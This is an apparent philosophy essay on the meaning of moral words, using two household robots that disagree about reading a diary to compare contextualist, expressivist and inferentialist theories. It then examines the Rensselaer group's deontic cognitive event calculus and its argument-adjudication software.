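If the Rubensteins hold both ideals, the storybook is the single best option, so Rodney must not read the diary. If the Müllers hold only the second ideal, the diary and the storybook rank equally, and a robot that goes by their ideals may read either. A single meaning of "must" can produce both replies when each household has its own ordering source.

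A short program could do this calculation, but it would need a ranking of the ideals as well as a list of them. Suppose the children hide the storybook. The two remaining options each meet an ideal that the other fails, so neither beats the other and both count as best. By the Rubensteins' ideals, Rodney may then read the diary, which the parents surely didn't intend. To prevent this, someone has to tell Rodney that privacy matters more than entertainment.

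Kratzer's ranking can at least handle conflicting ideals. In one of her examples, the former principals of a kind of university in Maori society recommended, between them, both that the pupils practise striding and that they do not. No situation satisfies both, so if "must" meant "true in every situation that satisfies all the recommendations", everything would be obligatory, because no situation could be a counterexample.

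The ideals also have to describe a situation without using moral words, or the account would use "must" to explain "must". Lawmakers rarely write that way. Kaufmann reports Nauze's objection that the Dutch tobacco law itself contains the phrase "it is forbidden". Kaufmann does not think this refutes the theory, because we can turn a law into a description of a world in which everyone complies with it. This is easy for "You must not read other people's private papers", which becomes "Nobody reads other people's private papers". It is much harder for "Treat guests decently", because we would first have to say what counts as decent treatment.

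*'Ought': Out of Order* argues that the ordering source was a mistake for moral and similar uses of these words. Finlay proposes relating "ought" to an end instead, as in "to keep our guests' trust, you ought to leave the diary alone". But speakers often leave the end unstated too, and two households may have different ends.

### Whose standard counts

On the view philosophers call contextualism, the unspoken standard is part of what a speaker asserts, so the robots do not contradict each other. Pravato compares words like "wrong" to the word "I". When one person says "I'm American" and another says "I'm not American", both can be telling the truth. Similarly, Rodney means "wrong by the Rubensteins' principles" and Ralph means "fine by the Müllers'", so both are right. The children's protest that Ralph does it all the time is then a bad argument, because it appeals to another household's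 principles.

Contextualism removes the contradiction rather too easily. Suppose one person says that Jim is tall, meaning tall for a twelve-year-old, and another denies it, meaning tall for a grown man. They will stop arguing once they notice the difference. But Mrs Rubenstein and Mr Müller may well keep arguing about diaries even after explaining that each was speaking by the principles of their own household. Contextualists can answer that people may disagree without either being mistaken. Many people judge disputes between very different cultures this way, but the answer is less convincing for two families on the same street.

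Relativists about moral words try to keep the contradiction. They hold that "Reading the diary is wrong" expresses the same proposition whoever says it, but that the proposition can be true for one person assessing it and false for another. In Kratzer's terms, the ordering source comes from the person judging the remark, who need not be the speaker. Rodney therefore judges Ralph's "fine" false by the Rubensteins' principles, and Ralph judges Rodney's "wrong" false by his own household's principles. The robots still contradict each other, since one denies what the other affirms, but the relativist can say which of them is right only relative to a standard.

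Invariabilists can answer that question, and they can even keep Kratzer's semantics, provided that "morally wrong" always refers to the same ordering source. Pravato objects that nothing in the way people use moral words singles out one standard. For any kind of act, Pravato argues, there is a standard that counts it as wrong and another that does not, and both fit everything that fixes the meaning of "wrong". The word "dark" is different, because someone who calls a cloudless noon "dark" has not understood the word. Pravato proposes that a moral sentence expresses a "cloud" of propositions, one for each possible standard, some true and some false. An invariabilist could accept the cloud, as Pravato allows, and add that one standard is correct as a matter of moral fact. A person could then understand "wrong" perfectly without knowing which standard is correct.

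On all of these views except the error theory, a robot needs a standard to use "wrong" correctly, including priorities for when ideals conflict. Under contextualism, the robot also has to recognise whose standard applies in a conversation, while under relativism it has to apply its own standard to everyone's remarks. If invariabilism is right, the robot needs the correct standard, which is a problem for its manufacturer because people disagree about what that is.

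### Disapproval, and what becomes of it after "if"

Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude to it, usually disapproval, rather than describing it by some standard, as truth-conditional theorists think. An early version is the emotivism of the English philosopher A. J. Ayer. Spodniak and Kováčová (2022), in *Perspektívy inferencializmu v sémantike morálneho diskurzu*, cite Ayer's view that someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" asserts nothing that could be true or false. If another person strongly objects, Ayer thought, it makes no sense to ask which of them is right.

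They can still disagree, in the way that two people disagree when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. *Building bridges with words* (Warren, 2018) quotes this example from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who counts it as disagreement only if neither person is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. So if Rodney disapproves of reading diaries, Ralph does not, and neither minds what the other thinks, their attitudes differ but they do not disagree in Stevenson's sense.

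The best-known difficulty for expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem, which takes its name from Gottlob Frege and the English philosopher Peter Geach. Suppose the Rubenstein children, having failed with Rodney, think of asking Ralph over to read them the diary. Rodney reasons:

1. Reading the diary is wrong.
2. If reading the diary is wrong, then getting Ralph to read it is wrong.
3. So getting Ralph to read it is wrong.

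This is modus ponens, the most basic pattern of argument with "if". In the first line, Rodney expresses disapproval of reading the diary. In the second, the same words follow "if" and express no disapproval. Someone who sees nothing wrong with reading diaries, or who hasn't made up their mind, could accept the second line. So if the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the word seems to mean different things in the two lines. Rodney's argument would then be invalid, like one that switches between a river bank and a bank that holds money, yet it is plainly valid. Questions raise the same problem, since a child who asks "Is it wrong?" is not disapproving of anything.

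Negation is even more awkward for expressivists. The philosopher Nicholas Unwin noticed that a sentence about someone's moral opinion has three places where "not" can go, while the expressivist's paraphrase has only two.

| Opinion | Expressivist's paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Anna thinks reading the diary is wrong | Anna disapproves of reading it |
| Anna does not think reading it is wrong | Anna does not disapprove of reading it |
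| Anna thinks not reading it is wrong | Anna disapproves of not reading it |
| Anna thinks reading it is not wrong | ? |

When Ralph says in the last line that reading the diary is fine, Ralph is expressing an opinion. That takes more than not disapproving, since a toaster doesn't disapprove either. An expressivist could say that Ralph is expressing a different attitude, tolerance. But Mark Schroeder, an American philosopher, objected that this doesn't explain why tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it, as it must be if "It is wrong" and "It is not wrong" are inconsistent. Believing both that grass is green and that it is not is inconsistent because the two contents cannot both be true. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes to the same content, so their inconsistency can't be explained that way.

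Schroeder worked out a solution in which "wrong" expresses being *for* blaming people for an act, and "not wrong" expresses being for *not* blaming them, which restores the missing "not". Schroeder had to complicate the theory to make it cover descriptive sentences, and in the final version "Murdering might be wrong" expresses the same attitude as "Murdering is wrong". Schroeder acknowledged that some part of the theory had to change.

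### Rules that lead into and out of disapproval

In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021), Incurvati and Schlöder propose a solution that combines expressivism with the inferential approach to meaning. They agree with expressivists that "wrong" gets its meaning from its connection with disapproval, but they deny that the word expresses disapproval directly. On their view, its meaning consists of rules that let us infer disapproval from assent to a sentence containing "wrong", and assent from disapproval.

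They write +A for assent to A, which we express by answering "Yes!" to a question, and ⊖A for dissent, which we express by answering "No!" D stands for disapproval. These are the rules we need for the robots:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| from D(a), infer +wrong(a) | whoever disapproves of a is committed to assenting to "a is wrong" |
| from +wrong(a), infer D(a) | whoever assents to "a is wrong" is committed to disapproving of a |
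| from +(not A), infer ⊖A | whoever assents to "not A" is committed to dissenting from A |
| +A and ⊖A clash | nobody can consistently assent to A and dissent from it |
| from +(if A, then B) and +A, infer +B | modus ponens, for assent |

Rodney's argument now works. Rodney disapproves of reading the diary, and is therefore committed to assenting to "Reading the diary is wrong". Rodney also assents to "If reading the diary is wrong, then getting Ralph to read it is wrong". By modus ponens, Rodney must assent to "Getting Ralph to read it is wrong", and is therefore committed to disapproving of that too. The steps in between treat "wrong" as an ordinary predicate with the same meaning in both premises, so the "if" clause doesn't have to express an attitude.

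The account also gives Ralph's reply a meaning without adding a special attitude of tolerance. Ralph assents to "Reading the diary is not wrong", which commits Ralph to dissenting from "Reading the diary is wrong". This dissent clashes with Rodney's assent. The "not" means the same as in "Grass is not green". Incurvati and Schlöder do take the clash between assent and dissent as basic. They reply to Schroeder that everyone has to start from some unexplained inconsistency, and that we can observe this one in how people answer questions.

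Dissent alone is weaker than Ralph's remark. Suppose Alice says that X or Y will win an election and Bob answers, "No! X or Y or Z will win." Bob rejects Alice's claim without asserting that X and Y will both lose. If Z then drops out, Bob can accept what Alice said without changing his mind. Similarly, a cautious robot could dissent from "It's wrong" because it doesn't know enough about the diary. Ralph's "not wrong" also rules out "It might be wrong", so Ralph could not come to agree with Rodney without a change of mind. The theory can therefore distinguish "is not wrong" from "might not be wrong". It can also distinguish "is wrong" from "might be wrong", which Schroeder's theory cannot.

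The robots may not clash in practice. Incurvati and Schlöder treat an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, the assumptions that people in a conversation share. Rodney's proposal and Ralph's cannot both succeed in one conversation. But in the original story Rodney is talking to the Rubenstein children and Ralph to the Müller children, so both proposals could succeed. The conflict appears when the neighbour brings the robots together, or when the children quote Ralph to Rodney.

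This is a good answer to Frege and Geach, but it leaves open which attitude D stands for. Warren notes that someone who calls the *Star Wars* prequels awful also has a negative attitude but is not making a moral claim. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested, roughly, that to call an act wrong is to endorse guilt or resentment over it as rational. On this view, an amoralist who calls murder wrong but does not care would mean something else by "wrong", and so would people whose morality centres on shame or disgust, although we seem able to argue with them.

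Rodney may well be an amoralist. For an expressivist, a robot needs an attitude to use "wrong" correctly, and a robot without one only repeats other people's verdicts. Incurvati and Schlöder require slightly less, because their rules determine what speakers are committed to, whether or not they live up to it. If someone assents to "It's wrong" without disapproving, and a listener points this out, they must start to disapprove or admit a mistake. To honour that commitment, a robot would need some state that functions as disapproval by making it refuse, warn and object.

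### What licenses "wrong" and what it commits us to

Moral inferentialists keep the rules but drop the special attitude. Warren applies Brandom's account of meaning to Adam, a man who says that eating meat is wrong. Part of what Adam means is "upstream", in the claims that would justify his remark, such as that animals are sentient and that we should avoid harming sentient creatures. The rest is "downstream", in what the remark would justify, including changing his diet and reproaching his friends. For Rodney, the upstream part might be that reading the diary would hurt the guest. Downstream, Rodney should refuse to read it, object when others do, and apologise after reading it by mistake.

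Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, describes Brandom's account of how moral words lead to action. (This is James Brown, the Sheffield philosopher, not the Brown who wrote ROLE.jl.) On this account, we may reason directly from "Repeating the gossip would gratuitously harm someone" to "I shall not repeat the gossip". Saying "It is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm" makes explicit that we accept inferences of this kind, so that others can challenge them, just as "if" lets us state the inference from rain to wet streets. Since these inferences belong to the word "wrong" wherever it occurs, inferentialists say they have no Frege-Geach problem to solve.

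They explain disagreement as a conflict between commitments. If Amy says that eating meat is not wrong, she and Adam are committed to incompatible ways of behaving, whatever either of them feels. The robots' commitments also conflict once they judge the same diary, because Rodney's answer rules out reading it and Ralph's permits it.

But if the meaning of "wrong" lies in its inferences, people who make different inferences seem to mean different things by it, and so do not disagree. Warren illustrates the problem with Thrasymachus, who argues against Socrates in Plato's *Republic* that justice is the advantage of the stronger. Their inferences about justice have so little in common that, if each person's habits determine what he means, the two are talking about different things. A defender can reply that the public rules of Greek bind both men, whatever their habits. This reply works for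 one eccentric in a community, but not for whoever wrote the condemnation of sex between men in Leviticus, because his inferences probably fitted his own community's standards. To say that the same rules bind him and us, we would need rules that don't depend on what any community does, and inferentialists had hoped to avoid such mysterious things.

Warren's solution is that when we say two people mean the same thing, we are recommending that everyone treat their words alike, rather than reporting a hidden fact about those words. The aim is for reasons offered on one side to count on the other. Warren quotes Mark Lance and John Hawthorne, who describe translation as an attempt to form one community out of two. The children do something like this when they bring up Ralph, because they treat what goes on at the Müllers' as a reason at the Rubensteins'.

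That fits the children well, but Warren oddly makes it partly up to Adam whether he disagrees with a foreigner. That seems to be something Adam could discover. Wilk (2019), in *Metaethics for Neo-Pragmatists*, separates the objectivity of moral discourse from the standing to take part in it, which are easy to confuse here. Wilk regards moral discourse as fully objective, since no claim in it is immune from challenge, but holds that only members of the relevant community have the standing to make moral claims within it. On that view, Ralph might have a good case against the Rubensteins' rule but lack the standing to press it.

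On the inferentialist account, a robot must master the inferences involving "wrong" to use the word correctly. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, says mastery requires at least a general disposition to follow these inferences, though other things may sometimes override it. Sinclair concludes that for moral concepts the dispositions must include ties to motivation, which makes the view related to expressivism. James Brown reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it is to believe that something is wrong. A disposition to say so sincerely is not enough, because people can deceive themselves about their moral beliefs, and their conduct reveals what they actually believe. So a robot that reasoned flawlessly about "wrong" in conversation but still read the diary whenever a child asked would not have mastered the word.

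### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a case that is hard for nearly everyone to explain. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but most philosophers agree that they do not mean what we mean by the word. If a visitor from Earth argued with them about the chemistry of "water", both sides would stop once they understood that they were talking about different liquids.

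On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to guide their conduct and to praise and blame each other. But suppose that our moral judgments ultimately track the consequences of acts, while theirs track duties that hold whatever the consequences. Horgan and Timmons suggest that they might also feel a little more guilt and a little less sympathy than we do. A visitor from Earth calls it right to break a promise in order to spare several people some harm, and a local calls it wrong. Horgan and Timmons think that even after someone explained to them what lies behind their judgments, the two would still take themselves to disagree about what is right.

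The two-planet case was originally aimed at the view that "wrong" refers to whatever property regulates our use of it, as "water" refers to H₂O. Contextualism has a similar problem, because it gives the two planets different standards and so removes their disagreement. Relativists can preserve the disagreement. Expressivists can too, since people on both planets express disapproval, but less easily if they have to define that attitude so narrowly that the extra guilt makes a difference. For inferentialists, the result depends on which inferences count towards meaning. The two planets draw mostly the same conclusions from "wrong", such as blame and refusal, but differ in what justifies calling something wrong. If every inference counts, the word means different things on the two planets. If only the steps to blame and action count, it means the same thing on both, but its meaning then leaves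 out the reasons for calling something wrong.

Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that our intuitions about the words of an imaginary language are no evidence of what those words mean, because only competent speakers of the language would have the authority to say. This is a fair criticism of Moral Twin Earth, but it doesn't apply to the case of Rodney and Ralph, because they speak English.

Whether Rodney and Ralph disagree depends on how they use the word "wrong". G. E. Moore argued that however one defines "good" in other terms, it remains an open question whether something that fits the definition is good. The Rubenstein children could likewise grant that reading the diary breaks a house rule and still ask whether it is really wrong. If Rodney's program treats the two as the same, then Rodney's "wrong" means "against the rules here", and the robots disagree no more than two traffic wardens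 enforcing the rules of different towns. If Rodney can doubt a Rubenstein rule, give Ralph reasons for keeping it, and give it up when Ralph has better ones, then the robots do disagree about the diary, and Rodney may also join in the parents' own arguments.

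## Hypergraphical inferential semantics and the logic behind it

A robot that gives reasons for a rule, and drops the rule when someone offers better reasons, needs some way to represent beliefs, duties and arguments. The Rensselaer group has been building logics for this since the 2000s, and its theory of meaning, hypergraphical inferential semantics (HIS), is based on them. According to HIS, the meaning of a sentence lies in the network of inferences it takes part in, and the logics determine what those inferences are.

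Bringsjord claims that these logics amount to the universal method of reasoning Leibniz dreamed of. He first announced this in Turin in 2016, on an anniversary of Leibniz's death, and an appendix to *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) records the claim.

### From a logic to a cognitive calculus

A logic in the textbook sense has three parts: a formal language, a set of inference rules, and a semantics that defines when the formulas are true. The group calls its own logics cognitive calculi. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes how to make one from an ordinary logic in three steps.

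First, we add operators for mental verbs such as "knows", "believes", "perceives" and "desires", and a way to state within the language that one formula is provable from others. Then we delete the semantics, rewriting anything we want to keep from it as rules of inference. Finally, we add rules for the new operators, for example that whoever knows something also believes it. The meaning of "believes" is then only what these rules let us do with it.

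The mental verbs need operators of their own because ordinary predicates give the wrong results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show this with a detective story. An agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing. So if "knows" is an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and prove that the agent does know that Moe is the killer. This gives us a contradiction, even though all three statements could be true.

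The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each formula about knowledge or belief with a single letter before it passes the problem to an ordinary first-order prover. This leaves no name for that prover to swap. ShadowProver then applies the rules for the mental operators itself, and alternates between the two kinds of reasoning until it finds a proof.

### Knowing, intending and being obliged

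The calculus that matters most for Rodney is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC. "Deontic" means "to do with duty", and the event calculus is an older first-order theory of how events change the world over time. DCEC adds these operators to it, where a and b are agents, t is a time, and φ and χ are formulas:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
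| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | if φ holds, a ought at t to make sure that χ |

The last operator takes two formulas, a condition and a duty, and the duty must be that some action happens or does not happen. Older logics of duty have only "it ought to be that χ", which leads to contradictions. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known one in 1963. In a version for Rodney, it ought to be that Rodney does not read the diary. It ought to be that, if Rodney does not read it, Rodney does not apologise to the guest, because an apology would only alarm the guest. If Rodney does read it, Rodney ought to apologise. Suppose that Rodney reads the diary. The older logic derives from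 the first two statements that Rodney ought not to apologise, and from the third and the fact that Rodney reads the diary that Rodney ought to. In DCEC the two duties about apologising have different conditions, and only one condition is true.

The operators get their meaning from about fifteen rules, which the group calls inference schemata. Four of them are especially useful for the robots:

| Rule | Plain reading |
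|---|---|
| from K(a, t, φ), infer φ | what anyone knows is true |
| from K(a, t, Γ) and a proof of φ from Γ, infer K(a, t′, φ), where t′ is not before t | agents know everything they could prove from what they know |
| from S(a, b, t, φ), infer B(b, t, B(a, t, φ)) | if a tells b something, b believes that a believes it |
| from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) | if a has a duty, believes it has it, and believes that the condition for it holds, a knowingly intends to fulfil it |

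Under the third rule, when Rodney says that reading the diary would be wrong, the children believe that he believes this, though they needn't believe it themselves. But the rule doesn't allow for a child who suspects that Rodney is bluffing.

The fourth rule makes the link between "ought" and motivation part of the logic. Sinclair and James Brown argued that nobody has mastered "wrong" without some disposition to act on it. In DCEC, an agent that correctly believes it has a duty, and believes the time for it has come, must intend to fulfil it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the rule in a simulation of a runaway trolley, where the program believes that it ought to save two people and concludes that it intends to. DCEC therefore rules out amoralists who recognise a duty but are not moved by it, although such people seem to exist. The group has used a dialect of the calculus to model *akrasia*,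 or giving in to temptation against one's principles, but an akratic person, unlike an amoralist, feels some motivation to fulfil the duty.

*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* also has a rule that equivalent conditions carry the same duties. "Equivalent" should mean "provably equivalent". If two conditions counted as equivalent whenever both happened to be false, a duty to apologise if one reads the diary could imply a duty to apologise if the moon falls into the sea.

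### Why the group gives up possible worlds

The usual semantics for "knows" and "ought" uses possible situations, as Kratzer's account of "must" does. Rodney knows that the diary is private if it is private in every situation that, for all Rodney can tell, might be the actual one. The group rejects this approach for several reasons, some stronger than others.

One of them is psychological. In *Slate*, a paper about a program that helps people reason, Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues point out that when we ask people why they believe something, they give an argument rather than describe a relation between possible worlds. This doesn't prove much, because speakers don't cite rules of grammar when we ask why they put a verb where they did, yet those rules may still describe their speech correctly.

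A better reason is that in a possible-worlds model, an agent can know something without any grounds for it, because the model contains only situations and links between them. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, an agent in a cognitive calculus knows something only if its belief is based on a proof or argument. This matters for moral language because we expect people who call something wrong to be able to say why.

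In possible-worlds semantics, agents automatically know every logical consequence of what they know. This is its best-known defect, and the group cannot claim to have escaped it, because the second rule in the table has almost the same effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord grant that people are not like this, and suggest that the rule suits organisations and careful strategists better. It doesn't quite suit Rodney either, because DCEC contains first-order logic, in which provability is undecidable, so no program can work out everything that Rodney knows under the rule.

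They also value the freedom to add new operators, which they allow "as long as a new construct has appropriate inference schemata". They do not define "appropriate", and Prior's "tonk" shows how much depends on it. But they use this freedom well in their work on the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about acts with both good and bad effects. The doctrine requires, among other things, that the good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones and that the bad effects are not a means to the good ones. The program therefore needs an account of what makes one effect a means to another.

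Govindarajulu and Bringsjord identify means by a computation on proofs. They start with a proof that one effect occurs and a later effect follows, then delete every premise that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the later effect no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. For example, if a stone hits a window and the window breaks, taking away the stone leaves the window whole. In the trolley simulation, the program permits diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, because the two people on the main track would survive even if the side track were empty. It does not permit pushing someone in front of the trolley, because without that person's body nothing would stop it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out an awkward consequence of the definition. If the first effect is a bat's hitting the window, we have to take away the window too, so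 we can no longer use the test to learn about the bat's role.

### Why a hypergraph

An ordinary graph is a set of points joined in pairs by lines. In a hypergraph, one link can join any number of points. Representing arguments requires such links because several premises often support a conclusion together when none would alone.

A murder puzzle in the Slate paper is a good example. Someone who lives in Dreadsbury Mansion killed Aunt Agatha, and the only residents are Agatha, the butler and Charles. A killer always hates the victim and is never richer than the victim. No one hates everyone. Agatha hates everyone except the butler, and Charles hates no one Agatha hates. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates and everyone who is not richer than Agatha.

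We can show that Charles didn't kill Agatha. Agatha is not the butler, so she hates herself. Charles hates no one whom she hates, so he doesn't hate her, and therefore he didn't kill her. The conclusion that Charles doesn't hate Agatha needs two premises, that she hates herself and that he hates no one whom she hates. If we drew a separate arrow from each premise, either would appear to be enough, so we draw one link from both to show that both are needed.

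The butler can also be ruled out. He hates Agatha and Charles because Agatha hates them both, and he can't also hate himself because no one hates everyone. But he hates everyone who is not richer than Agatha, so he must be richer than she is. A killer is never richer than the victim, so the butler is not the killer, and Agatha must have killed herself.

In Slate, each statement is a box, and each inference is a link from its premises to its conclusion. The paper follows an imaginary user named Ulric, who first suspects the butler. Slate reports that this is inconsistent with the facts. Ulric then asks for a proof that Charles did it, and Slate returns a countermodel, a situation in which all the stated facts hold and Agatha killed herself. Finally, Slate finds a proof that Agatha killed herself. Countermodels belong to model theory, so the group's software made good use of models even though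 the group's theory of meaning leaves them out.

A hypergraph can also show more than one independent argument for the same conclusion. Reading the diary might be wrong because it breaks a house rule, or because it would hurt the guest. Each argument gets its own link, so if the parents repeal the rule, the other link remains. The group has continued to develop software of this kind. Presentation slides on the website of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describe the group's current proof system as "patented" and "hypergraphical", and report about 2,200 users and 70,000 proofs and arguments.

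It is less clear how a hypergraph can be a semantics. A calculus is complete if its rules can prove everything that is true on every interpretation. In their 2021 appendix, Bringsjord and colleagues write that it makes no sense to ask whether a cognitive calculus is complete, because it has no interpretations. A page later they write that cognitive calculi do have a formal semantics, in which hypergraphs take the role of interpretations and possible worlds, and they mention the prospect of proving completeness after all. These statements are compatible if hypergraphs are a new kind of interpretation made of arguments. But if a hypergraph is only a diagram of a proof, completeness would just mean that everything provable is provable. A completeness theorem would be informative only if someone specified which hypergraphs there are without relying on the rules.

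### Arguments weaker than proofs

Most reasons people give for moral claims don't prove them. The children argue from what Ralph does, and Rodney may only be fairly sure that the notebook on the table is a diary. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* gives a simpler case, in which Alice sees a blue cube on a table and Bob, beside her, says it is an orange sphere. We can use deductive logic to show that they are not both right, but not to decide whom to believe.

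The group deals with this by attaching strengths to beliefs. Slate has nine, from "certainly false" to "certain", with "counterbalanced" and "beyond reasonable doubt" in between. The user assigns strengths to the starting points and to individual inferences, and the program computes the rest. The later calculi number the levels. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) numbers them from 1, "more likely than not", to 6, "certain", with level 5, "evident", applying to what we directly perceive. The 2021 paper adds zero and negative levels, so that believing something at level 3 is the same as believing its negation at level −3.

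A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise, provided the premises are consistent. If Rodney is certain of the rule about private papers but believes at level 3 that the notebook is a diary, then Rodney believes at level 3 that reading it is forbidden. This is easy to compute and to explain to a child, but it overrates long arguments. Ten independent premises that are each a little more likely than not support a conclusion at level 1, although it is very unlikely that all ten are true.

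The 2020 paper also uses the levels to answer an objection to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In Edmund Gettier's 1963 example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that Smith does know it, but only at level 1. This reply seems to misidentify the problem, which is luck rather than weak evidence. Even if Smith had much better evidence about the Ford, his belief would still be true only by coincidence.

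When arguments conflict, a program called ShadowAdjudicator decides between them. The inductive-logic paper compares it to the judge in a game where one player defends a statement and another attacks it, except that any number of players may take part. Every step, even an analogy, must follow an explicit rule, so a machine can check that the players have applied the rules correctly. Hlobil treats defeasible reasoning differently. In implication-space semantics, a new premise makes a good inference bad, whereas in the Rensselaer calculi the old argument can stay in the hypergraph while a stronger opposing one overrides it.

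The 2021 paper tests the idea on a military decision. A squad suspects that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack, and wants to know whether destroying the building would satisfy the doctrine of double effect. That turns on whether the benefits outweigh the harm, and four reports come in:

| Report | What it claims | Are the benefits great enough? | Strength of the judge's "no" |
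|---|---|---|---|
| high-altitude drone | nobody is inside | no | 3 |
| low-altitude drone, faulty | someone is both inside and not inside | undecided | 2 |
| wall-penetrating radar | two people are assembling a weapon | yes | 1 |
| low-altitude drone, repaired | the two are civilians, and the weapon is a car engine | no | 3 |

The strengths here use a separate four-level scale, where level 4 means that every agent agrees. The judge ends at level 3 and advises against destroying the building. ShadowProver takes about three or four seconds per report.

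The advice is sensible, but the program's reasoning is less so. The high-altitude drone and the repaired one both count against the strike, although their reports contradict each other: one has the building empty and the other has civilians in it. By Bringsjord and colleagues' definition, other things being equal, it is more reasonable to believe whatever more agents believe. That is close to a vote, though they insist that their judge weighs arguments and does not merely count votes. If two radars had made the same mistake, the count would have been two against two.

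### What Rodney and Ralph can derive

Bringsjord and colleagues say that the act breaks a principle of the Rubenstein household but none of the Müller household's. The diary, the wording of the rules and the derivations that follow are our reconstruction, using the published rules of DCEC.

Suppose that the Rubensteins' principle is that nobody who works for them may read private papers aloud. In DCEC's notation, it says that for every agent a, time t and text x,

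worksFor(a, rubensteins) → O(a, t, private(x), ¬happens(action(a, read(x)), t)).

Rodney also needs a definition of "forbidden": an action is forbidden for an agent if some condition holds under which the agent ought not to do it. The derivation then runs:

1. Rodney works for the Rubensteins. (fact)
2. The diary is private. (fact)
3. If the diary is private, Rodney ought not to read it aloud. (from the principle and 1)
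4. Reading the diary aloud is forbidden for Rodney. (from 2, 3 and the definition)

If Rodney also believes 2 and 3, the fourth rule in the table of schemata adds that Rodney intends not to read the diary and knows this. When Rodney tells the children that reading the diary would be wrong, they come to believe that Rodney believes this.

Suppose the Müllers have only the principle that whoever works for them should entertain the children when asked:

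worksFor(a, müllers) → O(a, t, asked(a), happens(action(a, entertain), t)).

Ralph can derive a duty to entertain the children, but no duty to leave the diary alone. It can't derive permission to read the diary in the same way, because DCEC has no operator for permission. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord check that an act is not forbidden by checking that no prohibition follows from the program's background knowledge. So when Ralph says that reading the diary is "fine", Ralph has searched everything the Müllers' principles imply and found nothing against it.

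The two hypergraphs therefore differ in more than the verdict.

| Conclusion | What supports it | Rodney | Ralph |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot ought not to read the diary if it is private | the Rubenstein principle, and the fact that the robot works for the Rubensteins | yes | no |
| reading it is forbidden | that duty, and the fact that the diary is private | yes | no |
| the robot intends not to read it | that duty, the robot's belief in it, and its belief that the diary is private | yes | no |
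| reading it is permitted | the absence of any proof that it is forbidden | no | yes |
| the children believe that the robot believes its own reply | the robot's reply | yes | yes |

Rodney's conclusion rests on a short proof that anyone can check, and no new information about the household can invalidate that proof while its premises stand. Ralph's conclusion depends on the Müllers' whole set of rules. If Mrs Müller adds a rule about diaries, Ralph's "fine" no longer holds, even though none of the old rules has changed. Permission of this kind is also harder to compute than prohibition, because provability in full first-order logic is only semi-decidable. With rules as simple as these, checking the texts in the house one at a time would be enough.

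The Müllers could instead have an explicit rule that their robot may read anything in the house to the children. Ralph's "fine" would then have a proof like Rodney's, but it would conflict with any later rule against reading diaries, and someone would have to decide between them. This fits the original story a little less well, since there Ralph's act merely violates no principle.

Rodney's hypergraph also includes the children's protest as a rival argument. Ralph reads diaries all the time, Ralph does nothing wrong, and Rodney is in the same position as Ralph, so Rodney may read them too. The argument is only as strong as its last premise, which is weak because the robots work for different families. A judge that decides by the strength of the arguments would side with Rodney.

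On this reconstruction, the robots don't contradict each other. One formula is about Rodney and the other about Ralph, and the Rubenstein principle applies only to people and robots who work for the Rubensteins. That is the contextualist's view, but it depends on the clause "worksFor(a, rubensteins)". If we leave the clause out, the principle covers everyone. Rodney can then derive that the diary is off limits to Ralph too, and the two robots disagree. DCEC allows either version, and its rules don't determine which one the Rubensteins had in mind.

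The diagrams also don't settle what "wrong" means. As on Moral Twin Earth, whether both robots mean the same thing by the word depends on which inferences count toward its meaning, and in this case on whether a household's own principles count. The title of the group's 2020 conference paper, which RAIR Lab lists as *What is the Meaning of Culture-Bound Ethical Norms for Robots?*, suggests that the group wants to include those principles in the meaning. If so, it needs to explain how the children can understand both robots.

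### Who writes the formulas

Before any formal reasoning could begin in the example, someone had to decide that the principle is about private papers rather than embarrassing guests, that a diary left open on a table is still private, and that the principle binds only those who work in the house. These were all the interesting decisions, and they required understanding what the Rubensteins meant. The objection is that a robot reasoning from the finished formulas has not understood the principle, because the person who wrote the formulas had already interpreted it for the robot.

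The group's own systems support this. Slate accepts sentences in a restricted form of English that translates into logic without ambiguity, but the user has to rewrite ordinary English into that form by hand and must know its grammar thoroughly. According to the Slate paper, the rewriting loses some of the finer content of tense, which would matter in a sentence like "Doing that would be wrong". In the trolley simulation, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the program the duty to save the two people, though they would prefer it to work the duty out itself. On its page about Slate, RAIR Lab lists many things the program can do, then adds that it is not a replacement for human reasoners.

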